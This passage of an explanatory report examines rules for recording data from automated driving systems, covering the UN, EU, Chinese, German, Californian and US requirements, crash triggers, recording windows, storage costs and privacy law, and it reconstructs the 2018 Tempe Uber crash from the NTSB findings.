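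Images are valuable because they record the scene whether or not the ADS understood it. If the list of detected objects omits the unseen pedestrian, a person may still find her in the images. An image can also reveal the error in the hypothetical lidar that a garage refitted one degree out of line. In a picture 640 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, one degree is about 11 pixels, so the cyclist would appear visibly to one side of his logged position. This works only if the recorder stores a sharp enough picture and investigators know exactly where the camera was pointing.

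But camera images can't always replace raw data from other sensors. The unseen pedestrian was crossing at night. The car's lidar supplies its own light and detected its reflection off her, but a camera depends on headlights and street lamps, so its images may show only darkness. From those images alone, investigators could conclude that nobody could have seen her, even though the lidar had detected her.

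The images would not allow re-execution either, because that also needs a starting snapshot and any lidar and radar signals. The recorded events, movements, objects and images support a good reconstruction and let an investigator compare what the ADS perceived with what was there. They are much less useful for showing how the software arrived at that perception.

#### Access, and what the UN left for later

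GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises guidance that lets manufacturers store the data on or off the vehicle. Either way, anyone entitled to the data must be able to retrieve it readily through an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard. If the vehicle has controls for a human driver, its display must show when someone switched the ADS on or off, subject to data protection rules on the times. After a minor collision, a motorist could then show a police officer at the roadside, without any special tool, whether the motorist or the ADS had been driving.

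A fire can't destroy data that the vehicle has already sent elsewhere, but storing data off the vehicle leaves the evidence with a company that may be a party to the dispute. In February 2026 the recorder group discussed whether storage on the vehicle should be fire-resistant, but did not decide.

In March 2026 the recorder group also postponed a decision on near misses to a second phase of work, because it first needed to clarify what a near miss is and how recording one would improve safety. Chen and Hynd count near misses among the safety-critical events that the data should explain, along with collisions and emergency manoeuvres. The group put off deciding what an ordinary EDR should record in a vehicle with an ADS until it had worked out how far the two recorders overlap. A request on GlobalAutoRegs seeks authority to amend both GTR 26 and Regulation 185, so the drafters do not regard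 either text as final.

### How the list was chosen

Much of the reasoning behind the recorder list is in TRL's work for the UK's Department for Transport, which submitted the results to the UN group in March 2025. Chen and Hynd describe five steps. The researchers identified potentially useful data elements available in an automated vehicle, then asked TRL's collision investigators to separate the essential elements from the desirable ones. They drafted a specification for each priority element and checked it against international standards to confirm that the data were available and could feasibly be recorded. Finally, they wrote a framework for using the data to assess how the ADS had performed.

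The framework also serves as a check on the list of data elements, which had to be sufficient to determine whether the system was responsible, explain the context of the incident and identify the main safety issues. The researchers also invented plausible incidents and showed how an investigator would use each element to reconstruct them. An element stayed on the list because someone could name a question that couldn't be answered without it. This is close to fixing a list of questions and deriving the data elements from it, and it gave the UN group a reason for each element that members could challenge.

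Like NHTSA's survey of existing recorder files, the method starts from data already available in vehicles, so it is unlikely to identify evidence that no manufacturer has thought of collecting. Invented incidents also tend to contain the causes their writers expect. Chen and Hynd's colleagues have decades of experience in forensic collision investigation, which should reduce this problem, but most of that experience must be with cars that had drivers.

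#### Why planning is missing

None of the 24 elements TRL proposed came from the planning stage, in which the ADS chooses a manoeuvre. According to Chen and Hynd, time-series data should answer "what happened?" and "how did the ADS respond?", and allow regulators to compare the response with the one they expected. An investigator can answer both questions from what the ADS detected and what the vehicle then did, so the proposal did not need planning data. That data would be needed to explain why the ADS responded as it did.

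Planning data would probably have done badly on TRL's other criteria. The specification had to balance investigators' needs against the recording burden on manufacturers, and a planner may consider a great many possible paths every second. The data also had to fit existing standards, but planners differ so much between companies that a common format would be hard to define, and an end-to-end design may not have a separate planner to record.

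Investigators can often work out what a planner did from the stages before and after it. Suppose the log shows that the ADS detected a pedestrian three seconds before impact and that the vehicle began braking one second before. If the log also shows when the ADS commanded the braking, investigators can tell how much of the delay came from the decision and how much from the brakes. Chen and Hynd's proposal to log braking that the ADS initiates is therefore useful even to someone who cares mainly about planning.

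But two different faults could still leave the same log. In one case, the planner expects the pedestrian to stop at the kerb, so it doesn't brake until she steps out. In the other, it expects her to step out but wrongly calculates that the car will have passed her by then. Both logs contain an early detection and a late brake command. An engineer could tell from either log that the ADS responded too late, but not which part of the software to fix. Whether the log is enough for a finding of fault depends on the law. If the company is liable whenever its system drives worse than a competent person would, the reason for the delay doesn't matter, but if a victim must prove that the company was careless in a particular way, the outcome may depend on that reason.

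The gap also makes TRL's own framework harder to apply, because the framework is meant to reveal inconsistencies between what the ADS planned to do, what it did and what the manufacturer claimed about its safety. Without planning data, an investigator has to infer the plan from the commands or take it from the manufacturer's documents. Those documents can show how the ADS was supposed to behave in general, but not what it planned to do at a particular junction.

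#### Competing proposals

Other members of the group wanted different items on the list. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders and Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* lists a European Commission proposal specifically for end-to-end systems, submitted at the March 2025 meeting where Britain presented TRL's results. Such a system may have no list of detected objects to store. A rule could require the manufacturer to add a separate program that produces one for the recorder, but that list would describe what the program detected, not what the driving network responded to. Images avoid this problem because they mean the same thing whatever software is driving.

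In January 2026 Japan proposed additional data elements for the second phase, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Deferring additions let the forum vote on schedule, but vehicles built to the first version may stay on the road for years recording only the shorter list of data. Older American airliners also recorded less data than newer ones until their operators retrofitted them.

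Carmakers objected mostly to the amount of data. Their international association, OICA, and the European suppliers' association, CLEPA, submitted joint comments on how long the recording should last and what should trigger it in heavy vehicles. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), the two associations argue that sudden braking is too sensitive a trigger if the vehicle must then store the time-series data for several months. A lorry may brake sharply many times without hitting anything, and it would save another file each time. They consider a detected collision the only workable basis, perhaps supplemented by the airbag system or a new independent trigger.

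This objection is reasonable with regard to storage, but relying on detected collisions would exclude collisions the vehicle did not detect, as well as near misses, which the group has yet to decide about.

The industry lost a similar argument over ordinary crash recorders in March 2026, when the group discussed the next version of the EDR regulation. Companies opposed sampling 10 times a second because it would be burdensome to implement. Regulators wanted that rate for reconstructing accidents, and the group chose it over 2 times a second. The US had settled on the same rate in 2024.

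### Four other sets of rules

The European Union, China, Germany and California have separate recording rules, which cover somewhat different vehicles. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. China's GB 44497-2024, a mandatory national standard for the DSSAD, took effect in January 2026. In 2021, Germany added a list of required data for driverless vehicles to its Road Traffic Act. California's Vehicle Code sets a recording requirement that manufacturers must meet before the public can use their autonomous vehicles.

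| | Main data | Record of the surroundings | Storage and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU 2022/1426 | Occurrences, each with time and position, including messages to and from remote operators | No images in the list of occurrences | Oldest entries overwritten first; access under EU and national law |
| China GB 44497-2024 | Time-stamped events, plus data on the vehicle, the ADS and the people on board | A group of elements on the driving environment | Data must survive crash tests |
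| Germany, driverless vehicles | 13 items, including position, speed, software status and outside commands | Environmental and weather conditions; no images named | Operator stores the data and gives them to the federal vehicle authority on request |
| California | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | Sensor data of unspecified kinds | Read-only; kept for three years after the collision |

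The EU list extends the approach of Regulation 157 to vehicles that may have nobody in the driving seat. It drops the entries about handing over to a driver and adds the ADS's requests to a remote operator and anything the operator sends back. In the invented case of the taxi at the roadworks, the log would show the taxi's request and the control centre's instruction, but not what the car detected around the worker. The EU rule otherwise depends heavily on documents to establish safety. According to its recitals on EUR-Lex, automated driving is so complex that manufacturers must supplement the tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in "the relevant scenarios".

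Germany's list goes further on remote supervision. It includes commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside, the manoeuvres that the remote supervisor approved, and the quality of the connection, such as its delay and bandwidth. The connection data would help show whether the picture on the remote employee's screen arrived late. The list also includes which safety systems were on or off, so it would have covered something like the collision avoidance function that Uber's developers disabled.

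German law is also clearer than the UN texts about near misses. It requires the operator to store the data on occasions including accidents, near-accidents, unplanned lane changes or swerves, interventions by the remote supervisor and other disruptions to normal driving. It does not define a near-accident by distance or time, so the vehicle's designers have to decide what counts as one. The list of required data also doesn't include objects on the road, so the stored record of a near miss may show that the vehicle swerved but not what it avoided.

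For cars with a driver, an older section of the same act requires a record of only the position and time whenever control changes, the system asks the driver to take over or a technical fault occurs. Its strength is its rules on retention and access. The data must normally be deleted after six months, but kept for three years if the car was in an accident. The car's owner must also arrange for others to receive the data if they need them to pursue or defend a legal claim over that accident. This gives an injured cyclist a right to the log, whereas a requirement that data be technically readable would not help if the owner refused to share them.

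California's rule is almost the opposite of Germany's. It is three sentences long, covers only sensor data and lists no data elements. Read literally, "sensor data" means the raw signals from every camera, radar and lidar, including the lidar reflection of the unseen pedestrian. But the law does not specify which sensors to record, how often to sample them, or whether a heavily compressed version is enough. A manufacturer could store 30 seconds of low-resolution video and argue that it has complied, and an inspector would have little basis in the wording to disagree. NHTSA's sentence is similarly vague, but California's fixed recording period and three-year retention rule leave less room for evasion.

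Like the new UN approach, China's standard combines a list of dated events with more detailed data and extends them to the driving environment and the vehicle's occupants. It took effect a year before Regulation 185 can. China is also preparing a mandatory standard for the safety of the ADS itself. In June 2026 its industry ministry said this standard would build on GTR 26 with more detailed requirements for levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

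A log that satisfies one of these four regimes may fail another. A German operator's log could show the bad instruction to the taxi but omit the pedestrian, while a Californian log could show the pedestrian but omit the instruction, because a message from a control centre isn't sensor data. A vehicle that met both sets of requirements would leave much better evidence than one that met only one set, and a company that operates in several markets may find it simplest to build such a vehicle.

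### What US federal law requires

No federal rule requires an automated driving system (ADS) to record what it detected, what it decided or even whether it was switched on. Part 563 covers only the ordinary event data recorder (EDR), and only if the manufacturer installs one. NHTSA's standing order on crash reports does not change this, because what companies can report depends on what they chose to store.

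The United States helped write GTR 26. In January, NHTSA published *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice in which it asked the public whether the draft was feasible, whether it conflicted with existing US standards and how it might affect innovation. The June vote did not change American law, because each country that joined the 1998 agreement must follow its own process before any part of the text applies there. A country that decides it cannot adopt the text only has to explain why in writing.

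The law lets NHTSA attach conditions to exemptions from federal standards, so it could also require a particular company to record specified data without writing a rule for everyone. The standards assume that a vehicle has controls for a driver, so a company that wants to sell one without them may need an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) requests comments on interim guidance for commercial exemptions. These conditions would not apply to an ordinary car fitted with an ADS, such as many robotaxis, if it already meets the standards.

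The NTSB is the federal agency that most clearly wants a recording rule, but it can only make recommendations. Its *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* states that the agency's investigations, which include robotaxis tested on public roads, "underscore the need for data recording requirements". Until NHTSA sets such requirements, a company whose ADS drives in a state without its own recording law decides what to record and how long to keep it.

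## When must recording start, and how much can be kept?

A crash recorder must be running before anyone knows there will be a crash, so it uses a loop buffer, a block of temporary memory that holds only the latest few seconds of data. If the buffer has 70 slots and the recorder fills ten a second, the buffer is full after seven seconds, and each new sample then replaces the oldest. UN Regulation 160 on ordinary car recorders, as printed on EUR-Lex, calls this process "capture". When a trigger fires, the recorder keeps sampling for a set time and then copies everything to permanent memory.

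Engineers keep the loop in temporary memory partly because permanent memory wears out. In 2021 Tesla recalled about 135,000 cars because a flash memory chip in the touchscreen computer could be written and erased only about 3,000 times. A recorder that wrote every sample directly to such a chip could wear it out the same way.

With this design, investigators lose the evidence if the trigger never fires, or if it fires after the recorder has overwritten the relevant data.

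### Which triggers miss which crashes

Regulators and engineers have considered at least five triggers. The last one in the table, time to collision, is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept the same speed and direction.

| Trigger | Light impact with a pedestrian | Crash caused without contact | Needless files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag fires | Usually missed | Missed | Very few |
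| Speed changes by 8 km/h in 150 ms | Usually missed | Missed | Few |
| Vehicle detects a collision | Saved if the vehicle notices the contact | Missed | Few |
| ADS starts an emergency manoeuvre | Saved if the ADS reacted | Saved if the ADS reacted sharply | Many |
| Time to collision falls below a limit | Saved if the ADS detected the person | Sometimes saved | Many, unless the limit is very low |

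Ordinary recorders rely on the first two, so they may not save a file when a vehicle hits a pedestrian. Chen and Hynd want the recorder for automated vehicles to cover such collisions, as well as the moments when an ADS stops driving normally and falls back to a safer state.

A detected collision is a better trigger, but the car may not detect every contact. Some cars have pressure sensors in the bumper, used to lift the bonnet and cushion a pedestrian, and an ADS might also recognise an impact from its cameras or microphones. These may all miss a wing mirror clipping a cyclist's handlebar.

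Crashes without contact are harder still. Suppose a robotaxi changes lane in front of a motorcyclist, who brakes, falls and slides into a barrier. The taxi registers no impact and drives on. The lane change was smooth, so there was no emergency manoeuvre either. If the taxi had instead braked hard for a plastic bag, and the car behind had swerved into a lamp post, an emergency manoeuvre trigger would have saved the data. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), an industry standard with its own trigger threshold and minimum data list, notes that with no human driver the ADS "could be the only witness" of a collision, but in the motorcyclist's case the ADS has no indication that one occurred.

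Time to collision (TTC) could catch some of these cases, because it doesn't depend on contact. Connected Automated Driving's *Time to collision (TTC)* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, defines TTC for one vehicle following another at constant speeds as the distance between them divided by the difference in their speeds. A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) towards a stationary car 30 metres ahead has a TTC of 2.2 seconds. In the motorcyclist's case, the taxi would have to monitor the road behind it and compute how fast the motorcycle was closing.

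Criticality Metrics' *Time To Collision (TTC)*, a page in an online catalogue of risk measures, rates the simple version's validity as good for one car following another but much lower at intersections, where paths cross. The simple version is also poor at detecting sideswipes, since two cars side by side at the same speed have no lengthwise closing speed even as one drifts into the other.

Ordinary driving also produces low values. If a car brakes steadily at a rate a and will stop a gap g short of the car in front, the distance left at speed v is g + v²/2a, so

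TTC = g/v + v/2a

TTC is smallest when v = √(2ag), where it equals √(2g/a). A car that brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared and stops 2 metres behind a queue reaches a TTC of 1.4 seconds, at about 10 km/h. A trigger set at 1.5 seconds would save a file at many red lights. Ignoring speeds below 20 km/h would prevent this, but would also miss a car that rolls into a child in a car park.

*Criticality Metrics* recommends a more cautious measure, Worst Time To Collision (WTTC), for deciding which data to record. WTTC is the shortest time in which two road users could collide, given any movement open to them. It catches the sideswipe that plain TTC misses. But a car passing one metre from a parked van could hit it in √(2 × 1/7) = 0.53 seconds by swerving at 7 metres per second squared. *Criticality Metrics* gives 1 second as a target value for classifying scenarios, and at that setting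 a drive down a street of parked cars would trigger the recorder almost continuously.

All these measures depend on the perception software listing an object. In the invented case of the unseen pedestrian, the software never lists her, so there is no TTC to compute and no emergency manoeuvre. The impact is also too light to trigger the airbags or meet the speed threshold. The car saves a file of the crash only if it can sense contact without relying on its perception software.

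### The argument over a time-to-collision trigger

The UN's recorder group debated in autumn 2025 whether a low TTC should trigger the recorder, according to the papers listed on GlobalAutoRegs. At the end of September, the European Commission submitted a study by the German engineering firm fka of a "Euclidean" TTC, a name that suggests straight-line distance in any direction instead of distance along a lane. On 31 October, the carmakers' and suppliers' associations, OICA and CLEPA, submitted their position on the data a TTC trigger would record. GlobalAutoRegs lists the Commission's proposal to define and apply the trigger under 5 November, alongside the industry's own amendments to the recorder text. SAE then sent advice on thresholds, and in December the Commission submitted two more papers, one of which combined the Euclidean TTC with a predicted one.

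The Commission did not get a settled definition of a near miss because the group left it to its second phase. By May 2026, industry associations were describing the thresholds in the two draft regulations as following the triggers of ordinary recorders, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The industry has a reasonable case against a near-miss trigger, because thresholds are hard to set. A limit of 1.5 seconds might be triggered by ordinary stops at red lights, while a limit of 1 second might miss some frightening near misses. A regulator would need data from real drives to choose a limit, and different ADSs will compute different values for the same scene. The argument for a trigger is that collisions are much rarer than near misses, so a regulator who waits for collisions learns slowly. ITU (2022), a specification from a group at the UN's telecommunications agency, treats in-service monitoring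 as the way to find collisions, near misses and lapses in the software's awareness of its surroundings.

Regulators are also moving towards recording near misses in ordinary cars. A draft for the next version of Regulation 160, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, adds a trigger for automatic emergency braking. These events have their own "time zero", the moment from which the recorder counts backwards and forwards, because there may be no impact to count from. In July 2026 OICA and CLEPA proposed separate triggers for emergency braking for pedestrians, bicycles and motor vehicles, with the TTC at that moment stored to a tenth of a second, according to GlobalAutoRegs. So the same two associations accept recording TTC when the car has already reacted. This avoids triggering the recorder at red lights, but it also means the car records only the dangers it detected.

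### Lorries and buses

Heavy vehicles need different triggers because of their weight. If a 40-tonne lorry hits a stationary 1.5-tonne car at 50 km/h and pushes it along, conservation of momentum slows the lorry by only 50 × 1.5 / 41.5 = 1.8 km/h. A recorder that starts only when speed changes by at least 8 km/h would therefore miss a crash that could kill the people in the car.

UN Regulation 169, the rule for recorders in heavy vehicles, triggers recording on signs that something may have happened. A draft summarised on GlobalAutoRegs lists these as slowing by more than 3.25 metres per second squared for 0.7 seconds, standing still for 20 seconds, and the activation of a safety system. The draft also calls for room to store at least five events. The first sign amounts to losing about 8 km/h, the same speed change as in the American rule for cars. A car has to lose that speed within 150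 milliseconds, which takes about 15 metres per second squared, more than brakes can normally deliver. Firm braking is enough for a lorry because it has 700 milliseconds.

The 20-second "last stop" trigger is based on the assumption that a lorry that hits something will soon pull over. It works badly for a bus whose driver doesn't notice that a cyclist has gone under the rear wheels. The bus drives on, and a few busy stops can fill all five places in the memory with records of passengers boarding. Recording frequent stops also wears out the memory. A 2026 amendment would let the recorder hold last-stop data in temporary memory and save it permanently only if another trigger fires or someone turns off the master switch.

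The United States objected to this trigger from the start. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the US representative told the world forum that the European Commission and EU member states had ignored repeated concerns about the trigger's technical deficiencies and had gone ahead despite a lack of data on recorders in heavy vehicles.

OICA and CLEPA made a similar complaint about using these triggers in the automated driving rules. In their May 2026 paper, they argued for a detected collision as the trigger instead of sudden braking. They also called last stops and safety-system activations unreliable signs of a crash, since the period saved may not include one. In January, according to GlobalAutoRegs, they had asked the drafters to clarify which trigger applies to heavy vehicles with airbags.

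However, a collision can trigger recording only if the vehicle detects it, and the lorry in the example lost less than 2 km/h. An automated lorry would need contact sensors, or perception good enough to recognise that it has just hit a car. A prudent rule would also keep a sensitive trigger and let the company delete uneventful files after a few days.

### How far back the record must go

In one motorway incident that TRL worked through for the UN group, stopped vehicles were visible about 8 seconds ahead, which is 244 metres at 110 km/h. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops from that speed in 67 metres, so it could have waited until roughly 2 seconds before impact to brake and still have stopped in time. Even a five-second video would show the queue clearly throughout, and so would show that the car should have stopped.

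A short window makes it much harder to tell which part of the ADS failed. Suppose the sensors pick up the queue 8 seconds before the crash, but a software filter meant to remove false echoes from bridges and road signs deletes it almost at once. The list of detected objects is empty from 7.5 seconds before the crash. A log of the last five or seven seconds would look the same as if the sensors had never picked up the queue. The manufacturer could blame the sensors' range, and nobody could show otherwise. A ten-second log would show the queue appear and vanish, which points to the filter.

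Braking makes the problem worse because a car that slows down takes longer to reach the obstacle. Suppose the ADS recognises the queue at 244 metres but brakes at only 1.5 metres per second squared. The car hits the last vehicle at 51 km/h, 10.9 seconds after the queue came into view. A seven-second record starts when the car is 136 metres away, doing 89 km/h and already braking. It shows that the braking was too weak but not when it began, so an investigator can't tell whether the car also reacted late. Even a ten-second record would miss the first 0.9 seconds.

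TRL advised the group to record up to 10 seconds on each side of the trigger. The drafts of both the UN Regulation and, as GlobalAutoRegs reports, the Global Technical Regulation specify 7 seconds on each side for images. California asks for a much longer recording before a collision and none after it.

| Record | Before the trigger | After the trigger | Distance covered beforehand at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
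| UN images | 7 seconds | 7 seconds | 214 metres |
| TRL's advice | Up to 10 seconds | Up to 10 seconds | 306 metres |
| California, sensor data | At least 30 seconds | Not required | 917 metres |

In the motorway example, TRL's recording period would include the moment the queue came into view, while the UN's would start just after it. California's would start well before it, and would probably also cover most waits at an intersection, which was the reason for the 20-second American rule for ordinary cars. But California allows the log to stop at the impact, so it need not show whether the car then stayed where it was, rolled forward over the person it had hit, or was struck again from behind.

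The choice of trigger can lengthen the record. If the recorder starts counting when the ADS begins emergency braking, 2 seconds before impact, the same seven-second window reaches back to 9 seconds before the impact and still covers the 5 seconds after it. In the motorway example, that would include the deleted queue. It would not help with a car that never braked, because the trigger would be the impact itself.

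The recording window can also differ by type of data. In their July proposal for ordinary cars, OICA and CLEPA suggested 600 seconds of history for drowsiness warnings and 240 seconds for distraction warnings. A warning is a single number with a time, so ten minutes of warnings takes up almost no space.

### Thirteen kilobytes or ten gigabytes

Suppose a recorder keeps 23 numeric signals, such as speed, steering angle and the positions of nearby objects, ten times a second at 4 bytes each. Over the 14 seconds of the UN image window it stores

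23 × 10 × 4 × 14 = 12,880 bytes

or about 13 kilobytes. Now suppose the vehicle has eight cameras, each producing pictures of 2 million pixels, 30 times a second, at 12 bits (1.5 bytes) a pixel. Without compression, the same 14 seconds takes

8 × 2,000,000 × 1.5 × 30 × 14 = 10,080,000,000 bytes

or about 10 gigabytes, nearly 800,000 times as much. Arguments about recording "too much data" are therefore mostly arguments about pictures and other raw sensor signals.

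The numeric signals are so small that they hardly need a trigger. At 920 bytes a second, a robotaxi that drives 16 hours a day would produce 53 megabytes a day, and six months of that would fit in the 10 gigabytes that the 14 seconds of raw video takes up. If the motorcyclist's lawyer wrote to the company weeks later, it could still look up the taxi's speed and lane position, even though no trigger had fired.

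Saving 10 gigabytes of raw video takes about 5 seconds on a drive that writes 2 gigabytes a second, and the crash may have cut the power. In February 2026 the recorder group agreed on wording for power and communication failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

#### Compression

Ordinary video compression can reduce each camera's 720 megabits a second to about 8. The eight cameras together then produce 8 megabytes a second, and the 14-second record shrinks to 112 megabytes. A full day of video takes up 691 gigabytes, which fits on a one-terabyte drive. If the drive could take 3,000 rewrites, as Tesla's chip could, recording in a continuous loop would take nearly 12 years to wear it out.

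A day-long recording loop, instead of a seven-second one, would help with the crashes that every trigger misses. The police or a passer-by could report the motorcyclist's fall that afternoon, and the company could lock the footage before the recorder overwrote it. For crashes without contact, this seems better than refining the triggers further.

But compression saves space mainly by storing the differences between successive pictures and dropping faint detail, such as a person in dark clothes on an unlit road. It also makes re-execution less reliable, because the software would receive pictures slightly different from the ones it acted on, which could push a detection score across its threshold. A regulator could ask for light compression in the seconds around a trigger and heavier compression for the rest of the day.

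Raw lidar signals may be a better use of the space, since they would show the unseen pedestrian even in the dark. A lidar that measures a million points a second, at 8 bytes a point, produces 8 megabytes a second without compression, as much as the compressed video from all eight cameras.

#### Choosing what to keep

Yu Yao and Ella Atkins, engineers then at the University of Michigan, proposed a "smart black box" that makes these choices automatically. It assigns each stretch of driving a value based on what is happening on the road, groups similar moments together, and sets how heavily to compress each picture by balancing its value against its file size. When the memory is full, it deletes the least valuable data instead of the oldest. In simulated traffic with staged events of interest, it kept more of the valuable footage than the usual first-in, first-out recorder. Yao and Atkins also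 ran image-recognition software on pictures saved at different levels of compression to see how usable they remained.

This is a sensible way to collect data for improving a driving system, which was part of their purpose. As an evidence rule, it has the same weakness as a TTC trigger, because it depends on the software recognising that a moment is important. An ADS that fails to detect a pedestrian will score the moment like empty road and compress the data heavily, or delete it to make room for a dramatic but harmless cut-in. Keeping a random sample of low-value driving would correct the bias for research, but it would be little help to the pedestrian's family, because the crash would very likely fall outside the sample.

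#### What storage costs

CLEPA, the suppliers' association, argues in *Shaping the standard*, its response to the adoption of the UN rules, that "excessive or non-essential data retention" would inflate cloud storage costs, complicate vehicle designs and slow down compliance. The claim about storage costs holds only for some designs. At about 2 cents a gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, one 112-megabyte file costs less than a quarter of a cent a month to keep. If a sensitive braking trigger saved ten such files a day in every lorry, and the operator had to keep each for six months, each lorry would have about 1,800 files in storage at any time. Storing them would cost around 4 dollars a month, plus the cost of sending them over a mobile network.

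One file per real collision costs almost nothing, and a file for every hard stop costs a modest but noticeable amount. Raw video would multiply the hard-stop cost by 90, to several hundred dollars a month per lorry, which few operators would accept.

### Does logging compete with driving?

Cooper and Levy worry less about the cost of logging than about the time it takes. The car's computers must coordinate to log every event in the right order, and fast logs that put all events in a single order are still a research problem. They argue that logging takes computing capacity away from driving, and this coordination takes more.

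The effect is real, but measurements show it is small for the simplest kind of logging. Christophe Bédard, Ingo Lütkebohle and Michel Dagenais built a tool that records when each program in a ROS 2 system sends, receives and handles messages. With all of its recording switched on, a message took on average 0.0033 milliseconds longer to cross the system. A car at 50 km/h moves about a twentieth of a millimetre in that time. The delay from recording the order of events is negligible compared with the chance timer differences that Teper and colleagues measured, which moved the average delay by more than 80 milliseconds.

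That tool records the times of messages but not their contents. Copying the contents takes more computing resources. Eight cameras produce 0.72 gigabytes of uncompressed video a second, and reading that from memory and writing it elsewhere takes 1.44 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA's Orin, a processor that many carmakers use for automated driving, can move about 205 gigabytes a second, so the copying would use 0.7% of its capacity. Chips of this kind also have separate circuits for compressing video, so the main processors don't have to do it.

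Replay doesn't need a single order for everything that happened in the car, so Cooper and Levy's point about ordering is also less of an obstacle than it looks. Each program only needs to number its own messages as it reads them, which means no computer has to wait for another to agree.

To save effort, they suggest logging a random sample of operations, provided the sample is representative enough to work out the state of the system. This could show how often a car's computers disagree, but it would not be enough to replay a particular crash, which requires every input.

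Their argument is stronger for snapshots and the worst moments than for averages. A snapshot copies the programs' whole memory, in bursts of perhaps tens of gigabytes. A braking program that has to wait for a slow disk might miss its deadline even if logging takes up less than 1% of the computer's time on average. Engineers normally avoid this by passing data to a separate recorder through a queue, and dropping entries when the queue is full instead of making the driving software wait. This keeps the car safe but leaves gaps in the log. The gaps tend to appear when the computers are busiest, in crowded and confusing scenes where crashes are also more likely.

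Logging numeric signals, the order of messages and compressed images takes so little computing time that slowing the car's computers is a poor reason for leaving them out. A company that claims a full log for re-execution would slow the computers might be right, but it should have to show the regulator its measurements.

### How privacy law limits recording

Recording everything for six months would solve the trigger problem but harm privacy. A log of a car's speed and position shows where its owner sleeps, works and worships. The cameras also film people who never agreed to it, and police in San Francisco have asked robotaxi companies for footage to help with investigations that had nothing to do with the cars. A loop buffer protects privacy better, because a car that drives for an hour and brakes hard once keeps only 14 seconds of data.

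The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. A duty to record "all information relevant to the event" would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, as it was with the US department's own advice to keep as little personal data as possible. In Europe, though, the limit is law, and a company could be at fault for keeping too much or too little. A precise list would remove much of the difficulty, because the regulation allows a company to process personal data when a legal obligation requires it, and a company can show much more easily that data is on a list than that it is "relevant".

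EU rules for ordinary recorders are the strictest about what can be kept. Regulation 160 excludes the vehicle identification number, location, date, time and any information about the driver from the file. This suits a recorder used mainly for statistics, but would not work for one meant to show who or what was driving at a given time. By contrast, the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles require a time and position with each entry. Data protection also makes the on-board display in the UN's draft guidance less useful. According to GlobalAutoRegs, access to the times is restricted, so a police officer could see that the ADS was on but not when.

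In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives ownership of an event data recorder's data to the vehicle's owner or lessee. Others can retrieve it without consent or a court order only for a federal safety investigation, emergency medical care, or research that doesn't disclose the owner's identity. This is reasonable protection for people who drive their own cars, but a robotaxi's owner is usually the operating company or a business partner, so the Act gives control of the evidence to a likely defendant. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi would need the owner's consent or a court order to get the data, although NHTSA and the NTSB could still get it for their own investigations.

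The Act may also protect less than it seems to, because it uses the definition of an event data recorder from the federal rule for ordinary cars, which excludes audio and video. A private owner whose car uploads camera footage to its manufacturer would probably have to rely on the sales contract and state law.

European law gives the injured person a little more. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and a company need not delete data that someone needs for a legal claim. A cyclist filmed by a robotaxi could ask for the footage, although the company might have to blur other people's faces first. It is much less clear that the right covers the brake commands or the list of other objects the taxi detected, because those data are about the taxi.

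## Would the required records explain crashes already investigated?

Reports on past crashes are a good test of recording rules because the investigators have already worked out what happened and what evidence they needed. The NTSB has published full reports on three fatal crashes that involved automated control, at Tempe, Williston and Mountain View. This section considers how much of each crash investigators could still have explained if the vehicle had kept only one kind of record: an ordinary EDR file, the UN's time-stamped events, the 24 elements that TRL proposed, or a full log of everything its driving software read and produced. None of the vehicles had to keep the UN or TRL records, so the comparison assumes that those lists applied.

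### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental ADS was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 72 km/h. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the system classified her until the car hit her at 63 km/h.

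| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement | What the ADS did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | No reaction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (by lidar) | Standing still | No reaction |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | No reaction |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No reaction |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane | No reaction |
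| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No reaction |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No reaction |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

Cooper and Levy described sensors that disagreed for more than six seconds. The NTSB's figure is 5.6 seconds. The table lists the lidar as the source of every classification after the first radar detection, so the disagreement was mostly not between sensors.

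The changes in classification did so much harm because of how Uber's software predicted movement. It used an object's past positions and a goal that depended on its classification. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of following that lane. An unknown object got no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the object's past positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object each time her classification changed and, if the classification lasted, as something travelling along the next lane. The software could predict that someone would cross the road where there was no crossing only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

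Uber's software also delayed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard, and gave the employee no alert during that time. It defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently.

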